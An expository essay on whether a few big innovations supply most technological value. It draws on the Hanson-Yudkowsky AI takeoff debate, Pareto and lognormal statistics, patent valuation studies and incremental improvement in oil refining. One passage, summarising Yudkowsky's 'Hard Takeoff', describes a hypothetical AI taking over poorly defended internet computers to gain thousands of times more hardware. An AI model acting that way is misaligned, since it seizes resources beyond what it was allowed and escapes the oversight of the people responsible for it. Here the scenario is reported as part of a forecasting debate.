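# Are a Few Big Innovations Worth Most of the Total? The Evidence, and What AlphaGo Says About Jumps in AI

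## What lumpy progress means and how it is measured

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether one discovery could put one team far ahead of all the others. Some expect AI to advance as they think most technologies have, through many modest improvements that spread from firm to firm, so that no team leads by much or for long. Others think a few deep insights could supply most of the gain, and that the team holding them could within months, or even days, be too far ahead to catch. Progress is called "lumpy" when a few large advances supply much of the total.

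The answer affects how people should prepare. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the argument, gradual progress in AI would leave time to test weaker systems and involve governments, and the outcome would depend on many competing parties. If one system suddenly moved far ahead of the rest, its builders alone would control the process, and any method for making it safe would have to be ready before anyone could test the method.

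The disagreement took its best-known form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on their shared blog. The posts later came out as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a very fast, local rise in which one AI system overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky held that once an AI could redesign itself, its improvements would eventually lead to further improvements, and its capability would rise sharply within a single project. He also thought that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. Hanson expected fast growth too, but thought many developers would share it, because a useful system needs more detailed content than any one team can gather alone. By 7 December Hanson had decided that their main disagreement was about how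 local the growth would be, which depended on how powerful architectural insights are and how quickly people can find them. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he judged nowhere near enough to take over the world. Neither persuaded the other, and in 2017 they resumed the debate over a program that plays the board game Go.

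### Value, trend and lead

"Lumpy" can describe three things in this argument. Value is lumpy when a small share of innovations accounts for most of the benefit. A trend is lumpy when performance on some measure jumps above the line it had been following. The word can also describe a lead, which is the distance between the best team and the rest.

Hanson's own usage shifts between these senses. His 2018 blog post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, described lumpy progress as progress that arrives in fewer and larger packages than usual, which is close to the value sense. The post then turned to leads, saying that a team that finds a big lump might jump way ahead of the other teams. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, reports in its interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he thought AI unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning, which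 is a claim about the trend.

A big discovery may not produce a jump, and a jump may not leave the discoverer in front. These senses of lumpiness are easy to confuse because we expect each to lead to the next.

A jump can come from small, similar steps. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. While the pile was small, each neutron led on average to fewer than one further neutron, and any reaction died away. At layer 57 the average passed one and the reaction sustained itself. The pile's output jumped even though that layer was much like the one before it and was not a big innovation. *Lumpiness*, a wiki entry that collects Hanson's uses of the word, applies the same idea to AI, where many small insights might each do little until the last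 of a set is found, and then the system would suddenly get much better.

Innovations can also be valuable without giving their inventors a lasting lead. Hanson's example from the first week of the debate was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Few groups have had so many valuable ideas so early. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and the whole industry benefited from its work. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few key insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

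Some jumps have almost no value. When AI Impacts staff searched the history of technology for abrupt progress, they excluded measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons. One of their invented examples was weekly seltzer deliveries to a colleague's street during the months when her household found the cheapest shop.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests that a party arguably needs a large break in the trend to gain a decisive advantage. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human competence across most mental work.) Compounding makes this less certain. Suppose two teams start level, and one improves its system by 10 per cent a month and the other by 5 per cent. After five years the faster team is about sixteen times ahead, though neither team's progress has jumped. This requires only that the slower team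 cannot copy the faster one.

In the debate, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and copying is prominent among them. "Lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices, is just one of the factors. Leads also widen when resources are unequal and when past wins help a competitor win again. They narrow when information leaks, when firms share standards, and when firms need inputs from each other. Hanson thought leaks explained why the pioneers of farming and industry, which spread through imitation, were much less dominant than the one form of life that seems to have wiped out all trace of any other on Earth. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He said most of his own attention went to this factor.

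Yudkowsky argued for it in *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008. Money in a bond with fixed payments grows linearly. If the holder reinvests the payments, the growth rate is proportional to the sum already there, dy/dt = ry, and the sum grows exponentially. An AI that works on its own design reinvests at many levels at once. Yudkowsky expected such a system either to peter out or to "go FOOM", because a smooth climb at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader of the post replied that r can take any value, so the equation alone doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Hanson objected that dozens of factors usually speed each other up while diminishing returns work against them, and that the result is nearly always ordinary exponential growth with rare shifts to a faster rate.

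The same post describes a jump that needs no insight. An AI might be improving so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take fifty years. If it then gained control of the poorly defended computers on the internet, it would have thousands of times as much hardware. Its performance would leap and it would open a lead, even though its methods were no better than the day before.

### How heavy is the tail?

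Hanson's 2018 post rests on the claim that research on innovation clearly shows most of the value is in many small innovations. Whether that is right depends on how value is distributed across innovations. Nobody has said how uneven that distribution must be to count as *lumpy*, so it is more useful to measure the unevenness with a number, such as the share of total value that comes from the most valuable tenth of innovations. If every innovation were worth the same, that share would be 10 per cent.

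Two families of distribution come up often in this field. Both are heavy-tailed, which means the chance of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially.

The Pareto distribution takes its name from Vilfredo Pareto, the economist who plotted the fraction of people whose wealth exceeded each level. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) gives the definition in those terms. Above some lower cutoff c, the fraction of cases larger than x is

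(c / x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) is the tail index. When x doubles, the fraction of cases above it falls by a factor of 2^α, so it halves if α is 1 and drops to an eighth if α is 3. A small tail index therefore means very large cases are relatively common.

The share of the top tenth follows in a few lines. Call the fraction at the top p. The smallest case in that group has size c × p^(−1/α), from the definition. In a Pareto distribution the average of all cases above any threshold is the same multiple of that threshold, α/(α − 1), as long as alpha is above 1. So the top group's total is p × c × p^(−1/α) × α/(α − 1), and the total for everybody is c × α/(α − 1). Dividing one by the other leaves

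share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

With p at 0.1, that comes to 22 per cent when alpha is 3, 46 per cent when it is 1.5, and 81 per cent when it is 1.1.

A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such distributions arise when many independent factors multiply together, as they might if an invention's earnings depended on its quality, its market, its timing and its maker's skill at selling. The spread is measured by σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A case one standard deviation above the median on the log scale is 2.7 times the median at sigma 1 and 7.4 times at sigma 2. The top tenth's share of the total is Φ(σ − 1.28), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z and 1.28 is the point that cuts off the top tenth. This gives 39 per cent at sigma 1 and 76 per cent at sigma 2.

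| Distribution | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | Share of top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, alpha 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| Pareto, alpha 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, alpha 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 39% | 9% | 2% |
| Lognormal, sigma 2 | 76% | 37% | 14% |

The Pareto with alpha 1.1 and the lognormal with sigma 2 give the top tenth of cases similar shares of the total value. But the top 0.1 per cent hold more than half of the total under the Pareto and about a seventh under the lognormal. So a finding that "the top 10 per cent hold most of the value" doesn't show whether a single giant innovation is likely, which is what the two sides in the AI debate want to know. Data on the extreme tail could settle the question, but by definition there are few cases there.

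In these terms, Hanson's claim is that the top tenth holds less than half of the total. For a Pareto that requires alpha above about 1.43, and for a lognormal sigma below about 1.28. Mark Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* puts the tail index of wealth in the United States at about 1.1, at which the richest 20 per cent would hold about 86 per cent of it. (Newman gives the exponent as 2.1 because he uses the density of cases at each size, which adds one to the tail index.) By the same method, he calculated that the top fifth of websites receive about two thirds of all visits and that the largest tenth of American cities house about 60 per cent of the country's people. The "80/20 rule", by which a fifth of cases produce four fifths of the result, holds exactly only at a tail index of about 1.16.

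According to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), the variance is finite only if the tail index, alpha, is above 2, and the mean is finite only if alpha is above 1.

When variance is infinite, each case is still finite, but the measured spread keeps growing with the sample because sooner or later a case turns up that dwarfs the earlier ones. Between alpha 1 and alpha 2, the sample average still settles down, but more slowly than it would with finite variance. Cutting the error in an average tenfold normally takes a hundred times as many cases. At alpha 1.5 it takes a thousand times as many, and at alpha 1.1 a hundred billion times. With a tail like that, a survey of a few hundred inventions gives a very poor estimate of what the average invention is worth, and a century without a huge innovation is poor evidence that none is coming.

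At alpha 1 and below, even the average never settles. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018), written with wireless networks in mind, collects the known results on how the largest case compares with the total. If the mean is finite, the largest case's share of the total shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. If alpha is strictly below 1, the largest case keeps a sizeable share however many others arrive, and the ratio of the total to the largest case averages 1/(1 − α). The total is therefore on average twice the largest case at alpha 0.5 and ten times the largest case at 0.9. Nguyen also proves that the largest case's share rises steadily as alpha falls.

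Real fields contain a finite number of innovations, so the largest one can still hold a large share of the total when the index is a little above 1. At an alpha of 1.5, the largest of a thousand innovations would hold roughly a tenth of the total, and the largest of a million would hold roughly a hundredth.

All these results assume that the cases are independent draws, but innovations build on each other, and the value of one often depends on many earlier ones. A Pareto law also tends to fit only the upper end of real data. Researchers find that wealth follows an exponential distribution for most of the population and a power law for the rich, so a top-share formula that assumes a power law for everyone will mislead. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns more generally that figures researchers calculate from an assumed law may agree with the data much less well than direct tests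 of the law do. Where someone has added up what the top tenth actually earned, that total is more reliable than any fitted alpha.

### Years of progress and Elo points

Top shares don't show the trend, because they leave out the order in which things happened. AI Impacts instead measures discontinuities, which are jumps above a metric's past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which the progress came early.

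In an invented example, the longest flight by an electric drone was 100 kilometres in 2000 and 200 in 2010, and a new model flies 400 in 2012. If the earlier trend was linear, drones had been gaining 10 kilometres a year, so the extra 200 kilometres are 20 years of progress in 2 years, a discontinuity of 18 years. But the two earlier records fit an exponential trend equally well, with range doubling every ten years. The new model's doubling is then 10 years of progress in 2, a discontinuity of 8 years.

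The difference matters because AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of at least 100 years "large", and does not count anything smaller as a discontinuity. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers favoured an exponential trend when the data were ambiguous, which would exclude the drone. They subtracted the years that had actually passed, so a field that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once does not count as discontinuous. They also reserved the word "robust" for jumps that a researcher judged a clear departure from an established trend, because it is not surprising when a new point misses a line drawn through three scattered ones.

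Measuring discontinuities in years of progress makes the same improvement look larger in a slow-moving field. If a field improves by 0.1 per cent a year, a product 10 per cent better than the last is about 95 years ahead of its time. If a field doubles its performance every year, a product has to be about a thousand times better to reach even the ten-year mark. A huge discontinuity in a slow-moving field can therefore matter little. In a fast-moving field, as AI has been, a lead of only one year can mean twice the performance of the nearest rival, yet it does not count as a discontinuity.

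The choice of metric can also create a jump or remove it. The essay on Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took over the gradualist side of the argument, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at a tenth of a point and triples each year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 a few years later changes society completely. On the right scale neither year is unusual, but people would have found that scale only afterwards. Christiano avoids this problem by using a measure that people already track. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

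Board games have a scale of their own, the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If two players have ratings A and B, the expected score of the player rated A is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A gap of 100 points gives the stronger player 0.64, a gap of 200 gives 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again, so a player 800 points ahead expects to lose about one game in a hundred. A steady rise of so many points a year is therefore already exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

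Suppose the best chess programs have been gaining 50 points a year, and a year after the last record a new program beats it by 350 points. That is 7 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of 6 years, which is too small for AI Impacts to report. But the new program would score about 88 per cent against the previous champion, so the jump would be very large to anyone interested in the lead.

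Whether progress looks lumpy also depends on what the chart's horizontal axis measures. *Hard Takeoff* reports an observation by Michael Vassar, a participant in the discussion, that people who put steadily more hours into chess seem to gain rank at a steady rate, while a search program usually needs exponentially more computation to climb through the same range. If a developer suddenly gives a program a hundred times more hardware, its rating will jump when plotted against time but may stay on the earlier trend when plotted against computation.

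## What patented inventions earn

The most direct evidence on how unevenly inventions earn money comes from patents. Owners pay fees to keep patents in force, license them to other firms and sometimes sell them, and economists can estimate an invention's value from each of these decisions. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compiled eight data sets on inventions from private firms and universities. The top tenth of cases in each set earned between 48 and 93 per cent of that set's returns.

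Two of the sets consist of patents that their owners valued in a survey: 772 German patents and 222 related American ones. Two more record licence income, from 118 bundles of Harvard patents and from several hundred inventions a year at six American research universities. The others cover venture-backed start-ups (two samples, of 383 and 670), 110 companies that had sold shares to the public, and new drugs. University licences were the most uneven, with the top tenth earning at least 91.5 per cent of the royalties in every year. The top tenth's share was about 60 per cent for the start-ups and about half for drugs, which is still very uneven. Among 64 new drugs that reached the American market between 1980 and 1984, annual US sales peaked at more than $700 million for the top tenth and about $50 million for the median drug, in 1990 dollars.

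Hanson's claim that most value lies in many small innovations requires the top tenth to hold less than half of the total value, but in nearly all of these sets it holds at least half. However, the top tenth of the German sample is about 77 patents, not one dominant invention. The figures also measure only value, not trends or leads.

Scherer and Harhoff were mainly interested in what this unevenness means for people who fund research. A company or ministry that backs many projects usually relies on good and bad luck partly cancelling out, so that the uncertainty about the average return falls with the square root of the number of projects. When returns are this uneven, the uncertainty starts so high that it stays large even across many projects. A lognormal distribution in which the top tenth holds 84 per cent of the value, as in the German survey, has a sigma of about 2.28. If a funder backs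 a hundred independent projects with such returns, the standard deviation of the average return is 1.3 times the expected return. With a thousand projects it is still 42 per cent of the expected return, and with ten thousand it is 13 per cent. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that even large portfolios remain substantially risky, and that people should judge a technology programme by its few big successes rather than its many failures.

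### Putting a price on a patent

The German values are the owners' own estimates. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, surveyed the holders of German patents with a 1977 application date who had paid the fees to keep them in force for the full term. Vigil and Zhang (2022), two consultants who reviewed this literature for use in court, explain in *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* that owners had to give the smallest sum they would have accepted for the patent if they had known all along how much profit it would bring. The owners then placed each patent in one of five bands, from less than DM 40,000 to more than DM 5 million.

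Each answer to that question is a guess, made years later, about a sale that never took place. The sample also leaves out every patent that its owner let expire before full term. A related study, *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, found that full-term patents were significantly more valuable than those allowed to expire early. Including the early-expired patents would increase the number of patents much more than their total value, so the top tenth of all patents probably holds an even larger share of the value than the survey suggests.

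Renewal fees let researchers estimate what patents are worth without surveying anyone. In many countries, owners must pay a fee, which usually rises over time, to keep a patent in force. An owner who lets a patent lapse rather than pay a 500-mark fee in the tenth year presumably expected less than 500 marks of further benefit. Schankerman and Pakes (1985), in *Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries*, combined the fee schedules of Britain, France and Germany with the proportion of patents renewed at each age, and inferred the distribution of values that best explained those choices. Ariel Pakes published a fuller version in 1986. By Vigil and Zhang's account of it, the top tenth of patents held 69 per cent of the value in France, 56 per cent in Britain and 47 per cent in Germany. The bottom half held about 2, 3 and 7 per cent respectively. The German data covered only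 granted patents, while the French and British data covered applications in general, so German examiners may already have removed many of the weakest cases.

This method is weakest for the most valuable patents, where evidence would be most useful to the AI debate. An owner who pays every fee shows only that the patent is worth at least the fees. It could be worth ten thousand marks or ten billion. Any estimate above that minimum depends on the shape of the distribution the researcher has assumed.

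Renewal data cannot show whether patent values follow a lognormal or a Pareto distribution, and the choice can greatly change the estimated share of value held by the top thousandth of patents. Vigil and Zhang used Mark Schankerman's 1998 estimates for French electronics patents, in which the patent at the 95th percentile was worth 113,403 and the one at the 99th percentile 481,429. They fitted a lognormal through those two points, which has a sigma of 2.12 and gives the top tenth of patents 80 per cent of the value. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.11 passes through the same two points and gives the top tenth 79 per cent. But the top thousandth holds about 17 per cent of the value under the lognormal and about 50 per cent under the Pareto.

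Licence income is more convincing than a guess or a model because it is money actually paid. But it covers only inventions that somebody wanted to license, and the university figures capture only a few years of each patent's life, so a patent at its commercial peak in those years will look more exceptional than it is. Another check comes from Germany, where employers compensate staff for inventions. *German employee inventors' compensation records* used the paperwork to estimate patent returns. These were also very uneven, but considerably lower than survey values, and most of the patents had earned little or nothing. The estimates were only weakly correlated with those based on patent renewals. So a few patents earn most of the money whichever method is used, but the methods often differ on which patents those are.

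The largest body of estimates comes from the stock market. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, valued about 1.8 million patents that American public companies received between 1926 and 2010. For each patent, they took the company's share-price return from Tuesday, the day the US patent office issues patents, to Thursday, and subtracted the market's return. They estimated how much of the remainder was due to the patent and multiplied that by the company's market value. Investors already expect about 56 per cent of applications to succeed, so the share price moves by only the other 44 per cent of a patent's value when it is issued. To correct for this, they multiplied the result by 2.27. If a company received several patents on one day, each got an equal share of the value.

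A patent's effect on its owner's share price is sometimes easy to see, but usually tiny. Amazon's shares rose 34 per cent in the two days after it received a patent in November 2001 on using electronic shopping carts to generate recommendations, adding $900 million to the company's value. But Kogan and colleagues estimate that patents account for only about 1.5 per cent of the variance in returns over the day of the grant and the two days after it. They put the median patent's value at $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, the mean at $10.4 million and the 99th percentile at $121 million, though they thought the overall level of these estimates looked a bit high. In a survey of inventors covering 7,752 European patents, about 68 per cent of the patents had a minimum selling price below €1 million.

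These estimates probably understate the inequality. To separate a patent's effect on the share price from noise, Kogan and colleagues assumed that the effect follows a bell curve cut off at zero, which makes very high values rare. *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024; published in *Organization Science* in June 2026) shows that the method tends to undervalue the best patents and overvalue the worst. When a signal is mostly noise, the best estimate for each patent stays close to the average, so the estimates vary less than the true values. Splitting a day's gain equally must narrow the differences further when a company receives a valuable patent and a worthless one on the same day. Arora and colleagues say the method is sound as long as researchers do not use it to compare groups of patents.

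The table gives the shares that Vigil and Zhang report or calculate. The ranges for the stock market and for citations (references from later patents) span four fields: pharmaceuticals, chemicals, mechanical engineering and electronics.

| Measure of value | Patents | Top 10% | Bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' survey | German, 1977 applications | 84% | – |
| Licence income | Harvard, 1977–1995 | 84% | – |
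| Licence income | Six US universities, 1991–1995 | 91.5–93% | – |
| Renewal fees | France, 1951–1979 | 69% | 2% |
| Renewal fees | Britain, 1950–1974 | 56% | 3% |
| Renewal fees | Germany, 1952–1972 | 47% | 7% |
| Renewal fees | United States, issued 1986 | 70% | 7% |
| Stock market | US public companies, 1926–2019 | 52–60% | 5–7% |
| Patent citations | United States, 1976–2006 | 35–45% | 12–19% |

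Vigil and Zhang also compared stock-market values for patents issued before and after 2000 and found no dramatic change in the shares. These figures give no sign that the value of inventions has recently become much more or much less lumpy.

### Lognormal or Pareto?

Economists agree that patent values are very uneven, but they disagree about how the highest values are distributed. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, found that university royalties and the returns on drugs and start-ups were closer to lognormal than to Pareto. A year later, Harhoff and colleagues fitted three distributions to the high-value end of their German survey. The lognormal appeared to fit better than the Pareto and the Singh-Maddala, a more flexible distribution whose upper end behaves like a Pareto.

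Much of the argument for the lognormal can be seen on a chart with size on the horizontal axis and the number of cases at least that large on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A Pareto distribution gives a straight line whose steepness is the tail index. A lognormal gives a curve that keeps getting steeper, because very large cases run out faster. In *Uncertainty and the Size Distribution of Rewards from Innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) measured the slope for each set of data over all the cases and again over the largest. The slope rose from 0.42 over all 772 German patents to 0.87 over the top 81, from 0.41 to 0.71 for the Harvard patents, and from 0.43 to 1.22 for the drugs of the 1970s, as it would under a lognormal.

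A lognormal is also plausible if an invention's rewards rise or fall by a random percentage every month, whatever their current size. The changes then multiply together, which produces a lognormal. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies simulated such a process, which economists call a Gibrat random walk, among other models that might have generated the data.

But a curve that bends at the bottom can still be straight at the top if, as with wealth, most cases follow one distribution and the largest follow a Pareto. Silverberg and Verspagen took this view in *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (2004). They accepted that the distributions look lognormal overall, but argued that the tails are heavier than a lognormal allows. They put the tail index for financial returns at around 0.7, which is low enough that patents might have no stable average value. For patent citations they got 3 to 5.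 The 2007 journal version gave a range of 0.6 to 1 for returns.

Their main tool was the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975. To use it, a researcher lists the cases from largest to smallest and decides how many of the largest, k, count as the tail. The next case down serves as the cut-off. The researcher divides each of the k cases by the cut-off, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio and averages the results:

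1/α = average of ln(size of case ÷ cut-off) over the k largest cases

This works because in a Pareto tail the average of those logarithms is exactly 1/α, wherever the cut-off lies. Suppose the four highest-earning patents in a list earned 100, 40, 20 and 15 million dollars and the fifth earned 10 million. Their ratios to the fifth are 10, 4, 2 and 1.5. The logarithms of these ratios average 1.20, so the estimated index is 0.84.

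The formula gives an index even if the tail is not Pareto, but the index then depends on the cut-off. In a very large sample from a pure lognormal with a sigma of 2, the Hill estimator gives an index of 0.63 if the researcher counts the top half as the tail, 1.06 for the top tenth, 1.48 for the top hundredth and 1.81 for the top thousandth. A low cut-off can therefore produce an index well below 1 in data with no Pareto tail. It can also lead to the opposite mistake, because including many ordinary patents can hide a real Pareto tail and make a lognormal look like the better fit.

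This second possibility is a reason to doubt the German result. *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories* (Sanditov 2005, preliminary draft) reports that Harhoff and colleagues counted every patent worth more than DM 23,000 as part of the tail. That threshold falls inside the lowest of the survey's five bands, so their "tail" may have included a large part of the sample. Silverberg and Verspagen estimated the cut-off from the data, and Sanditov interprets their work as showing that a Pareto distribution fits better once the tail starts in the right place.

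A higher cut-off leaves fewer cases in the tail, which makes the Hill estimate less precise. Its standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 30 cases, an estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the true index could easily lie between 0.45 and 0.95. With 10 cases, the range is about 0.26 to 1.14, and it is no longer clear whether the average exists. Even these ranges assume that the tail is Pareto and the cut-off is correct.

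Silverberg and Verspagen had huge files of patent citations from the European and American patent offices, but only three sets of financial values. Two were owners' own valuations, from the Netherlands and Britain. These came in bands, so the researchers needed a different method and tried several definitions of the tail. They applied the Hill estimator to only one financial dataset, a small set of Harvard licence revenues. The tail index for citations is therefore much better supported than the one for returns, though returns matter more to the argument about lumpy value.

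If the index were 0.7, the total value would average 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times the value of the top patent, according to the result that Nguyen collected. That patent would therefore hold at least 30 per cent of the total on average, whether there were a thousand patents or a million. At 0.6, the bottom of the 2007 range, it would hold at least 40 per cent on average. At 1, the top of the range, its share would shrink towards zero as the number of patents grew. Silverberg and Verspagen's range of estimates is therefore too wide to show whether one patent dominates the total.

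Under the lognormal from the German survey, with its sigma of 2.28, the most valuable of a thousand patents has roughly a tenth of the total value, and the most valuable of a million has about half of one per cent. The Pareto predicts a very different share at a million patents. At a thousand, the lognormal predicts roughly a tenth and the Pareto at least three tenths, and a single draw can move a sample from one to the other. Most of the financial samples contain fewer than a thousand cases, so it is not surprising that careful people have disagreed about them.

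An index of 0.7 would also be extreme for economic data. *Where does the tail begin*, a paper on choosing the cut-off, reports that the index for returns on financial assets in developed markets often lies between 2 and 4, and that the usual law for the sizes of cities and firms implies an index of 1. No invention can earn more than its customers have to spend, so an index below 1 can hold only over a limited range of earnings. The evidence supports a tail at least as heavy as a broad lognormal, but it doesn't establish that a single patent can be expected to earn more than thousands of others combined.

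Silverberg and Verspagen's much higher index for patent citations means that extreme cases are far rarer when researchers measure an invention by how often later patents cite it. More valuable patents do attract more citations, as *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* found from survey values for 962 inventions, but value doesn't rise steeply enough with citations to explain the difference. If earnings rose as a fixed power of citations, turning an index of 4 for citations into one of 0.7 for earnings would take a power of about 5.7, and a patent with twice as many citations would earn about fifty times as much. Kogan and colleagues found that one more citation, for a patent with a typical number of them, goes with only 0.1 to 3.2 per cent more value. Bessen (2008), in *The value of U.S. patents by owner and patent characteristics*, found that citations explain little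 of the variation in value. Much of the enormous profit from a few patents must therefore come from something other than their influence on later inventors.

### Earnings are a poor guide to importance

A patent's earnings depend partly on who owns it. *Large firms' innovation advantage stems from greater commercialization capabilities* (2022), a summary by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes research on 2,786 public manufacturing companies between 1980 and 2015. Larger firms earned more from their research because they captured more of the value of each invention. They were better at developing products and bringing them to market, which made weaker ideas worth pursuing, and their patents received fewer citations on average than those of smaller firms. Bessen likewise found that small owners' patents are worth much less than those of large corporations.

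The same invention could be in the top tenth at one company and worth almost nothing at another. Since firms differ enormously in size, some of the inequality between patents must reflect inequality between firms. This is a particular problem for the stock-market values, which Kogan and colleagues get by multiplying a percentage by the company's market value. Arora and colleagues warn against using these values to compare patents across firms or industries, because the method automatically assigns higher values to the patents of firms with more volatile shares.

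An invention can benefit customers, competitors and later inventors as well as its owner, so the owner's earnings are only part of its total value, and the proportion varies. IESE, a Spanish business school, points out that one patent can transform an industry without earning much, while another earns billions and adds little to the technology. Kogan and colleagues say that a minor advance can be very profitable if it keeps competitors out. A patent can also be cited often but be worth little to its owner. In 2001 IBM patented a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aircraft toilet. The patent received 21 citations, enough to put it in the top fifth for its year, but IBM valued it so little that it stopped paying the renewal fee.

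Nobody has measured the full public benefit of thousands of inventions, so we don't know whether it is as concentrated in a few of them as earnings are. It could be less concentrated if the largest earnings mostly reflect market power, or more concentrated if the most important inventions are the ones that competitors copy and later inventors build on for free.

Even the private value of a single patent can be hard to define. Arora and colleagues note that several patents often cover one product, and that the standard measures combine the value of the invention with the value of its legal protection. If ten patents are all necessary to make a drug, any division of its profits among them is arbitrary. Crediting all the profits to the main patent makes value look much more concentrated than dividing them equally does. In the model in Sanditov's draft, the more often later inventors have used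 a patented idea, the more likely the next one is to use it. Patents that begin equal can therefore end up with very different values, so a large final value is weak evidence that the original idea was exceptional.

Patent data also exclude inventions that firms choose not to patent. If firms kept their best inventions secret, as some theories predict, the most valuable cases would be missing from all of these figures and the real tail would be heavier. Mosel (2023), in *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection*, tested this with survey data from small European firms and found strong support for the older view that firms patent their most important inventions. The data probably miss far more of the small improvements. An adjustment to a machine, a better order of work or a slightly cheaper material may save money for years without anyone thinking it worth a patent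 application. Hanson believes that innovations like these supply most of the value.

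## Small improvements, and why economic growth looks smooth

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that most innovation is "lots of little things", with occasionally a few bigger ones. He repeated his 2008 point that big insights need many small ones to work, and added that this makes progress smoother. His example was the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. As he remembered it, progress was fairly smooth, and the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total. The best evidence for his view comes from economists who tracked the costs of one industry for decades instead of estimating the value of individual inventions.

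### Rayon, petrol and cotton

Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965) drew on unusually good data. The chemical company Du Pont gave him thirty years of detailed costs from several plants that made rayon, an artificial fibre, and let him question its staff. He estimated that technical change, rather than larger-scale production, accounted for a very high proportion of the gain in efficiency. Economists cite the book mainly for its finding that minor technical changes together cut costs more than major ones did. However, the plants' cost records begin after rayon was invented, so the comparison leaves out the largest innovation, rayon itself.

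Oil refining is a better test because the records include both the big inventions and the later improvements. Refiners make petrol by "cracking", or splitting the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied nine cracking processes that reached commercial use between 1913 and 1950. For four of them, he compared the resources used by the first commercial plant with those used after years of improvement. The table shows the hours of labour used to make enough petrol for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

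| Process | First commercial plants | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | – |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

From 1913 to 1955 the labour requirement fell by a factor of 140. Improvements to the Burton, Tube and Tank, and Fluid processes cut it by factors of about 6, 3 and 2, which multiply to about 34. The remaining factor of about 4 came from switching processes, all of it in the move from Houdry to Fluid, though some of it may be due to improvements in the Houdry process that Enos could not measure. The Tube and Tank process at first needed more labour than the improved Burton process it replaced, though it saved fuel and capital. Enos concluded that refiners generally saved more resources by improving a process than by replacing it.

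Later work on refining supports this. *Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994) compared the present value of the original processes with that of later changes to them, and found that the later changes gave the higher return. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the Fluid process was no more profitable to run in 1942 than the processes already in use. Its great value came from fifty years of improvements, none as brilliant as the original idea.

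But Enos's "improvement" includes building larger plants, which may take no new idea, and adopting advances from other industries, some of which may have been major inventions there. It also includes growing skill in running the equipment. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, found that in nineteenth-century cotton weaving, much of the shift towards saving labour came from what weavers learned, not from inventions. All these gains support Hanson's picture of gradual progress better than his claim about small *innovations*.

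### Growth across the whole economy

Refineries and textile mills could be special cases. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) tried to identify the sources of growth across nearly the whole American private economy between 1983 and 2013. They distinguished three: firms improving their own products, firms taking over a rival's market with a better version, and firms creating entirely new products.

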